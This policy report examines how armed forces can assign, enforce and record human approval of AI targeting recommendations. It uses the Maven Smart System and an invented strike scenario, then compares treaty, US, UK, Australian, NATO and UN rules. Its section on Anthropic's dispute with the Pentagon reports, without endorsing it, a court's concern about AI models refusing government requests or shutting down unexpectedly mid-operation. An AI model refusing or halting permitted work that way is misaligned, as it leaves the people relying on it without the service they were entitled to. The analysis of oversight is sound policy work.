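# Enforceable human authority over military AI recommendations: assigning, enforcing and recording approvals, overrides and escalation

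## From AI recommendation to human decision

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to propose or rank options, such as targets or weapons, for a human to decide on. Each proposal is a recommendation and normally comes with some of the data behind it and a confidence score. Armed forces have so far used these systems mostly for targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists the Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, along with Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and China's experiments.

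The people responsible for Maven say that humans make the decisions. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command fought that year's air campaign against Iran, wrote that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Palantir, which builds Maven, tells critics that its software makes no decisions to use lethal force and that people choose and approve the targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian article that draws on Reuters.

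These assurances may well be true, but an outsider can't tell, because "a human" could mean a general advised by a lawyer or a tired sergeant clicking through a list. To make the assurances checkable, an armed force has to name the person who holds the authority, build the system so that it cannot proceed without that person's valid decision, and keep a reliable record of what happened. Human authority is enforceable when all three conditions are met.

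### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and has been the main contractor since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

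Two products now carry the Maven name, and press reports often confuse them. NGA Maven analyses imagery for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite pictures and maps for the US government. The Maven Smart System (Maven for short) is Palantir's wider package. It combines satellite intelligence, reports from friendly units and social media posts in a single interface, as Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Large language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, let users query the data in ordinary language and help them develop possible courses of action.

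Maven has moved beyond the experimental stage. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day air campaign against Iran, took place between those two months.

### One recommendation, step by step

In US military usage, a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. Aftergood (2016) took that definition from a Pentagon manual in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*. The definition matters because a camera can show that a building exists, but somebody has to support with evidence the claim about its function, such as that the enemy commands troops from inside it.

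A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out a six-phase cycle for targets that planners know about well in advance, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. Targets that turn up at short notice go through a faster sequence called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) described these steps in their joint targeting publication, which they have since revised. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) mentions 50 revised definitions, so the exact terms vary with the edition.

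An invented example illustrates the steps. At 02:47 a model proposes a building as a command post, with confidence 0.94. The newest image of the building is 14 months old. The collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian objects, is three civilian deaths. A clinic stands 180 metres away. The chance to strike lasts 15 minutes, until 03:02.

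Maven finds potential targets by running computer-vision models over live satellite or drone feeds and putting a yellow box around anything the models label as one. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels, which CSIS calls quick and straightforward. Some intelligence may now reach commanders without this check. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of NGA, said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that no human hands had touched by June 2026.

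A detection becomes a candidate target when someone nominates it, that is, puts it forward for the staff to work on. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user does this by selecting the detected object on the screen. The invented building has a score of 0.94. That can safely be read as a 94 per cent chance that the building is a command post only if testers have checked that about 94 in every 100 proposals with this score turn out to be right. Unless the designers built the age of the image into the score, a 14-month-old image can score as high as one from this morning.

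Fixing a target means establishing where and what it is. At this step, intelligence staff vet the candidate by testing whether the evidence supports the label. Maven overlays the sources on one map, and it can sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries of them, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The formal act here is positive identification, which Italy placed at the fix step of dynamic targeting in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016). In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), the head of an agency that produces Maven's vision models, said that ensuring positive identification is the prerogative of the president, the defence secretary and the engagement authorities to whom they delegate.

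Vetting should raise doubts about the invented building. A headquarters could move out and a family move in within fourteen months, so a careful analyst would want a new picture or other evidence before going further. In a real case, a strike on the first day of Epic Fury killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence, as Breaking Defense noted.

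Tracking means keeping sensors on the target so that the staff's information from the fix step stays current. Even if the target is a building, people come and go in and around it, so an estimate of three deaths at 02:47 can be wrong by 03:00.

The target step includes most of the decisions. Validation comes first. The target's function must bear on the commander's objectives, and an attack must comply with the law of war. Maven outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue on the map. Next, the staff pair the target with a weapon. An algorithm recommends and ranks aircraft or other assets that could do the job, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This recommendation is separate from the one that classified the building as a command post, and a person can accept either without the other. A smaller bomb might lower the estimate of three deaths, but it would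 not address the age of the image.

A legal adviser then tells the decision-maker whether the attack would be lawful, but the legal duties rest on those who decide. CSIS describes a "policy library" in Maven that runs on a language model, but its purpose is to help staff with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, not to judge strikes.

The target engagement authority, the person empowered to order an attack on a given target, decides whether to approve it. (The term can mean the power itself.) Maven sends the approval request to the chain of command through a digital workflow, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system.

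Engagement begins with release, when the order goes to whoever fires. A Maven user can order the strike from the same interface that showed the yellow box. Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, understood from conversations with Palantir's representatives in May 2026 that parts of the platform can be automated so that a human approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved and passed on targeting information from a phone or tablet.

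Afterwards the staff assess the damage, using the same feeds, and Maven can store their assessments.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Probasco calls the manual process riddled with inefficiencies and openings for error. But every handover also gave one more person a reason to look at the target and ask about it. A single interface removes those opportunities unless its designers deliberately restore them.

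### A thousand an hour, and 20 people for 2,000

Two figures appear in almost every account of Maven's speed. Both are claims about capacity made by officials, analysts and the press, not counts of strikes.

The staffing figure is better supported. Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The result comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with basic simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Whitworth repeated the claim in May 2025 and added that the small cell could "even exceed" the old one. The date of the result is somewhat uncertain,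 because CSIS ties it to exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco tie it to 2022.

The comparison supports the claim that far fewer people can now push targets through the process. However, it compares headcounts from an exercise with those from an invasion, and it doesn't include error rates.

The figure of a thousand an hour was first described as a goal for decisions and later reported as Maven's capacity to generate recommendations. According to Probasco's report, army leaders wanted firing units to make a thousand high-quality decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, quoted the same research centre calling this the "ultimate goal". In his 2025 speech, Whitworth still spoke of a "new vision" that the army was trying to meet. By March 2026, Tom's Hardware had reported, citing The Register, that Whitworth had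 said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations per hour.

The earlier figure, a target for human decisions including rejections, had become a rate of machine output. Whitworth may have had new information in 2026, so the later version isn't necessarily wrong, but the earlier figure doesn't support it.

The difference matters for human authority because it affects how long people have to make each decision. A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If a single cell of 20 people had to make them all, with everyone deciding and doing nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. The army's vision refers to units in the plural, so the load per person could be much lighter. Still, a machine can easily produce recommendations at that rate, and a person can't repeatedly weigh the age of an image and the distance to a clinic in 72 seconds.

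Actual strikes came far more slowly than 1,000 an hour. Stanley said that Maven helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in the 38 days of Epic Fury, or about 14 an hour. The opening was faster, with more than 1,000 targets in the first day, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, is more cautious. In an interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she said that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports her capacity figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 a day with them. The higher figure is about a fifth of the 1,000-an-hour rate.

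Faster targeting also doesn't guarantee that strikes hit the right targets. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of military AI in US targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

### What the human can answer

Back at 02:47, the person with authority over the invented building has five possible responses.

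She can accept the recommendation unchanged. If she is authorised to do so, her acceptance is an approval, meaning a decision that lets the recommendation lead to action. She can modify the recommendation, for instance by choosing a smaller weapon or requiring a new image before going on. She can also reject it, or escalate by passing the decision to someone with higher authority or bringing in an additional reviewer. Finally, she can let it lapse by making no decision before 03:02.

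An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation, whether by modifying or rejecting it. Overrides can be less cautious than the recommendation, although people tend to picture a human restraining a machine. For example, a commander might order an attack even though the software has flagged a no-strike zone. Investigators would probably most want to read about this kind of override.

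The effect of a lapse depends on whether the human is in the loop or on the loop. A system with a human in the loop does nothing until a human acts, so if nobody responds at 03:02, the building stays standing, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts unless a human stops it and would destroy the building. On-the-loop designs are familiar from air defence, where incoming missiles leave little time for discussion. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the Patriot and Aegis systems of the 1980s could already engage missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched them into that mode.

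Maven officials say the system keeps a human in the loop for the decision to strike, but that describes only one step. Machine-generated intelligence can reach a commander without any human having checked it, and the commander then bases the decision on it. A human in the loop may also approve recommendations without exercising judgment. Manson describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

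### When authority is enforceable

For human authority to be enforceable, and not just a general promise that humans decide, an armed force has to assign it to a named person, the system has to enforce that assignment, and a record has to prove what happened.

Assignment means that someone could ask at any time who may approve an attack on a particular building and get a name. "The commander" is not enough if three commanders share the network, and "the targeting cell" is never enough, because a cell can't be questioned afterwards about what it knew. The named person must also have authority for that particular attack. An officer may be authorized to approve an attack on an empty warehouse but not one estimated to kill three civilians.

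Enforcement means that the strike cannot go ahead without the assigned person's valid decision. The usual method is an approval gate, a technical check that blocks the next step until a valid approval is present. If the rules reserve the decision for a colonel but the software sends the order for anyone who has the screen open, the colonel's authority depends on everyone else choosing to follow the rules. The pressure to break them is greatest when the window for a strike is only 15 minutes.

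Proof requires a decision record, which stores one recommendation, the human response to it and the action that followed. For the invented building, the record would have to show that the newest image was 14 months old and whether the person who responded could see the image's age on the screen. A record containing only "approved, 02:58" would prove that someone pressed a button, but not what information they had.

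An armed force can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If it hasn't clearly assigned who may approve an action, a software approval step will let anyone with the password approve it. A complete log can help prosecutors investigate a strike that nobody had authority to order, but logging alone doesn't prevent such a strike.

Maven has at least some of the parts needed to enforce approvals. Probasco describes a workflow that sends requests up the chain of command, and access controls that tailor the data and interface to each user's role or clearance. She left out details of the system because it is in operational use, so an outsider cannot tell from the published descriptions whether a user with access to the right screen could order a strike that the engagement authority had not approved.

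## What law and policy require of the human decision and its record

The officer with a 14-month-old image and 15 minutes to decide works under several sets of rules. A treaty governs her attack if her country has joined it. If she is American, the rules also include the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, its targeting doctrine, and the defence act that Congress passes every year. The company that supplied the software may also have written limits into its contract.

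Even together, these rules do not necessarily guarantee a human decision. As of December 2026, no rule discussed here clearly meets all four of these criteria: it is binding, it covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them, it requires a human decision, and it requires someone to keep a record of that decision.

### Article 57 and those who "plan or decide"

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take and assigns the main ones to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military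 advantage they anticipate.

Even after approval, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. If a drone operator sees children entering the invented building at 02:59, the approval given at 02:58 doesn't entitle anyone to carry on, even if it was proper when given.

Britain and several other states understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. If a drone could photograph the building again before 03:02, the officer would have trouble arguing that an image from the year before last, or a confidence score of 0.94, was enough. If no sensor could reach it in time, she would still need enough other evidence to justify attacking, because Article 57 makes no exception when time is short.

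The article applies to an attack regardless of the technology used to prepare it, so it covers decision-support systems even though it doesn't mention them. The word "plan" also extends the duties beyond the person who gives the order. An analyst who accepts the machine's label and passes it up as verified may well be planning an attack. States have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties extend. Switzerland limited them to commanders at battalion level and above through a reservation, which it dropped in 2005.

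Article 57 is worded for human decision-makers, and according to the Pentagon's law of war manual, the law places obligations on persons, not on weapons. But the article doesn't define how specific a decision must be. On one view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon over a stretch of road has decided upon an attack and must answer for it. The objection is that he can't have verified targets he knew nothing about. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that whoever activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The problem is smaller for recommendations about single buildings, since somebody can look at each one if there is time.

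Article 57 doesn't require a state to record the decision, what the software recommended or what the officer saw, but a state that intends to investigate violations will want such a record.

The treaty binds the countries that ratified it, including Britain and Australia. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Israel and Iran are not parties. For the countries with the most experience of AI-assisted targeting, the obligation therefore rests largely on customary law, whose details are easier to dispute.

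### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It binds the whole department and requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This is primarily a requirement that the weapon's design leave room for judgment. A separate provision tells the people who use the weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. The omission was deliberate, and in 2018 the US government told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that no single level of judgment suits every context.

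There is a good case for flexibility. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles can't approve each interception, and a rule that made them do so would get people killed or be quietly ignored. But a flexible standard has no fixed content, so nobody can show a breach until someone with authority writes down what level applies to a particular system and signs it. The directive partly meets this need by requiring senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. However, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and whole classes of weapon are exempt, including most semi-autonomous ones.

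The larger problem for decision support is what the directive covers. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The second definition includes weapon systems that cue or rank possible targets for operators. Maven seems to do much the same, but the definition applies to functions of a weapon system, and Maven is normally a planning tool. If Maven proposes the invented building and the officer sends an aircraft to bomb it, the weapon is the bomb, and the directive has little bearing on how the building got onto her screen.

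That answer becomes less certain the more directly the software is connected to the weapon. In the automated arrangement that Palantir's representatives described to Rozouvan, a human approves and the system connects sensor to weapon. One could reasonably call the whole chain a semi-autonomous weapon system, and different rules would then apply, even though the officer might see the same screen in both cases.

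The directive asks for auditable methods, data sources and design documentation, which would help someone investigate why a model labels buildings as it does. But it doesn't require a record of each recommendation and the response to it.

The Pentagon has a broader policy that does cover decision support, but it has much less force. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for "responsible AI", including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.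 Most had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 can't establish a department-wide rate.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the document is "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction. The office that helps teach people about it had authority to hire ten staff in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

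### The April 2026 doctrine and the June memorandum

Doctrine is more binding than advice but less binding than an order. American joint publications carry a standard instruction that commanders follow them unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The joint targeting publication covers the whole process from target nomination to assessment, so it applies to AI recommendations more directly than Directive 3000.09 does.

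The Pentagon revised that publication in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its account in June. The document is unclassified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018, so people outside the government have to rely on Bloomberg's quotations to learn what the doctrine now requires.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop and envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. It also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But other passages say that the forces must be careful not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for compliance with the law of war. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced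 decisions but does not provide them.

Bloomberg presented the revision as opening the way for AI to make critical wartime decisions. That fairly describes the new chapter's direction, but "may require" is a forecast and does not authorise anyone to field a system. The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That wording may leave out earlier steps, such as accepting the label "command post".

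The revision, part of which concerns civilian harm, appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on the school at Minab, in Iran. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the changes as the result of a multi-year process, and Bloomberg could not determine whether they drew on the Iran war. The reported passages do not require anyone to record individual decisions.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June that the president was directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. This was probably the same order and, if so, the deadline passed by early September.

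No revised directive had come to public notice by the start of December, but one may exist, since the targeting doctrine stayed out of the news for about two months. Congress should learn of a new text before the public does, because the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 version is the one to cite. The memorandum ordering the rewrite binds the officials it instructs but doesn't settle what the new policy will contain.

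### What Congress has enacted, and what it has only proposed

A statute is the strongest kind of domestic rule for the US military, since the defence secretary can't waive it unless Congress lets him. Congress has so far used statutes mostly to get information. It has required reports of changes to the directive and, through 2029, periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports help legislators oversee weapons but don't give them a record of who accepted which recommendation.

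Press reports have said that the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 makes targeting and launch authorisation "inherently governmental", but it remains unconfirmed whether this is a general rule for AI targeting. The wording appears to come from provisions on missile defence, where legislators worried about companies selling interception as a subscription service. A restriction on that business would not apply to the invented building.

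Even a much wider provision would do less than the phrase "inherently governmental function" suggests, because in American law it means a function that government personnel must perform and contractors may not. The rule would stop a Palantir employee from approving the strike, but it would not require the officer to examine the evidence or anyone to keep a record of her decision. Whether it would rule out software is arguable. Reserving a function for government employees could be read as requiring an employee's discretion, but a program owned and run by the armed forces could also be seen as merely their tool. Anyone relying on the statute to keep a human in the decision would want Congress to settle that point explicitly.

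The proposals for fiscal 2027 come closer. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, and the Arms Control Association's article sets out the main provisions. Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's old phrase, and systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft then gives those phrases some content. Systems must:

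- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or terminate;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target selection data and logic.

The last item would be new in American statute. In the example of the invented building, it should preserve the 14-month-old image and the reasoning that turned it into a score of 0.94. But a system could comply by recording only its own data and logic, leaving out who approved the attack, what that person saw, and whether she had the authority. It is also uncertain how the record rule would apply to a planning tool that doesn't fire weapons. The sections cover autonomous weapons and military AI together, and the scope of such rules depends on how the covered systems are defined.

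On reliability, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The draft would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. Despite these limits, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

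Most of the language comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text, along with substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's provisions therefore depend on the whole act being enacted, as does the House's AI incident-reporting programme. The Senate draft includes a similar repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a database can reveal that a model keeps mistaking clinics for barracks, but it would not include bad approvals that nobody noticed.

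None of this was law at the start of December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill had failed a week earlier, 50 to 46. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Democrats opposed both bills because of the war in Iran, so AI wasn't the obstacle. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise.

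If Congress doesn't pass a final act before 3 January 2027, the bills expire and Congress has to start again. That would delay the Senate's AI rules but might not hurt their prospects. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that adopted his text, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing. But a compromise reached in December could drop or weaken the record-keeping clause.

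### Britain, Australia and NATO

Britain's main rule, JSP 936, has the broadest coverage of the national policies compared here. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024 under the title *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, and it applies to AI across the ministry's work, including both targeting aids and armed drones. It is an internal directive that binds the ministry's staff and armed forces, but a victim of a strike cannot enforce it in court.

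JSP 936 implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The responsibility principle calls for clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of exercising human control throughout their life. The 2022 policy also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase has the same weakness as the American "appropriate levels", but JSP 936 assigns specific duties. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and escalate serious ones for approval.

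The responsible officer is accountable for how the organisation develops and uses AI, which is separate from being accountable for the strike at 02:58. An investigator could learn from the risk assessments what the ministry knew about the model before fielding it, but not who accepted its recommendation that night.

Australia adopted its own policy in March 2026. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, it had already described its general approach as a "system of control", a series of checks that runs from training and legal review of new weapons, through rules of engagement and targeting procedures, to evaluation afterwards. This approach reflects how targeting works, with human control spread over many decisions by many people, but it can make responsibility hard to locate. The 2019 paper described existing controls and created no new duty to record anything. It would be unsafe to assume that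 the 2026 policy requires a record of each decision unless its wording clearly says so.

NATO's defence ministers endorsed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and the alliance kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles apply to AI applications in general, including decision support. Allies commit to clear human responsibility under "responsibility and accountability", and to applications that people can understand and review under "explainability and traceability". An ally could meet the second commitment with good technical documentation, without logging individual decisions. The principles are political commitments, and NATO cannot punish an ally that neglects them.

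(The European Union's AI Act does make automatic logging compulsory for high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.)

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal nature, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

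A majority wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop". Counts of support differ because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's figure at the midpoint of the conference. The month before, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

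The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit, because the experts had already agreed on elements of an instrument that they can develop, but no state has yet accepted a new obligation.

Even a strong treaty might not affect the invented case. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A system that recommends a building and waits for an officer's approval is outside that definition, however little thought she gives to her answer. A military could easily avoid the treaty's restrictions by keeping a person at the screen with 72 seconds per target, unless the treaty included some test of what that person does there.

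### Limits that come from the supplier

A company can also restrict what its customer does with a model. The legal force of such a limit comes from the contract, so it can cover whatever the parties agree to write down, including decision support and records. The limit may not survive a serious disagreement with the customer. In 2026, such a disagreement tested the limits set by Anthropic, whose Claude models have run inside Maven.

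The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said that AI isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons, that humans should make the final decision to use force, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump also accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which Anthropic denied.

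When negotiations failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, then made the formal determination on 3 March. The designation lets the government keep a company's products out of its own systems and those of its contractors. Because he used two laws, the case split into two.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the first law. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it.

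The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in a 2–1 ruling on 25 September. The majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

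According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. The court also cited the model's reported refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

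Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the conclusion before completing the required review and that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November the request was still undecided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the second designation stands, and contractors that rely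 on Claude remain exposed regardless of the outcome in San Francisco.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that the military should control whatever can stop its operations. An approval gate can stop an operation, but the armed force designs the gate and its own officer can open it. A model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation follows rules written by a company that voters can't remove. Anthropic has an equally serious argument that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and shouldn't have to sell it for uses it considers unsafe. The two arguments conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuit, because a statute requiring human decisions would leave the supplier with less to insist on and the military would no longer depend on a vendor's consent.

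Anthropic's limit applied to weapons that act without a human. It did not restrict decision support, and US forces used Claude in the Iran operations. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the limit in full, the officer at 02:47 would have faced the same recommendation, based on the same outdated image.

### The rules compared

The answers below reflect the position at the start of December 2026. In the last column, "record" means a decision record.

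| Rule | Binding? | Covers decision support? | Requires a human decision? | Requires a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Yes, on states that ratified it; the US did not | Yes, through the attack it supports | Its wording assumes one, but not one per target | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the Pentagon; senior review can be waived | Only as part of a weapon system | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | No; design documentation only |
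| US responsible AI memo, 2021 | Weakly; not a department instruction | Yes | Oversight, not a decision on each case | No; monitoring encouraged |
| US joint targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Commanders follow it save in exceptional circumstances | Yes | Describes one as current practice; foresees change | None reported |
| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Yes, on the officials it instructs | Its 90-day order concerns weapons policy | Left to the new policy | Left to the new policy |
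| US defence act, fiscal 2026 ("inherently governmental") | Yes, as statute | General rule unconfirmed | Would exclude contractors; effect on software arguable | Not through that phrase |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Not law | Probably in part; depends on definitions | Human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" | Partly: target selection data and logic |
| House incident-reporting programme, fiscal 2027 | Not law | Depends on final scope | No; it concerns reporting | Incidents, not every decision |
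| UK JSP 936 | Yes, inside the ministry | Yes | Human responsibility and control, varying with context | Risk assessments, not each decision |
| Australian policy, March 2026 | As government policy, not statute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| NATO principles | No; political commitment | Yes | Clear human responsibility | Traceability, not each decision |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No instrument yet | No; weapons that act without intervention | Under discussion | Under discussion |
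| Anthropic's proposed contract limits | Only if the customer agrees | No | Yes, for the final decision to use force | None reported |

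## Deciding who may approve, reject and overrule

Most rules on military AI call for a responsible human but leave commanders to decide who that is. An officer who reads a recommendation needs to know whether she may order the attack, who may stop it once she has, and whether anyone may then restart it. Commanders can settle this beforehand by dividing their authority into separate rights, assigning each right to a role, and naming the person who fills that role on each shift.

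### How the power to strike moves down the chain

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the chain starts with politicians. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military leadership. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe turns the council's guidance into an operation plan, and the plan's targeting annex lists who holds target engagement authority. The task force commander may pass some of that authority to subordinate commanders if the plan permits. The delegation can depend on the type of target, the level of risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage. (The numerical limits are a subject of their own.)

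NATO's sample table for urgent targets shows which level of command may approve an attack on each type of target. A component commander, such as the head of the air or land forces, may approve an attack on a dangerous anti-aircraft missile system. An attack on a loaded ballistic missile launcher needs approval from the task force commander, and an attack on a political leader needs approval from the Supreme Allied Commander. The table also lists the applicable rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how troops may use force. This is most of an authority matrix, but a duty roster still has to connect each level of command to a person.

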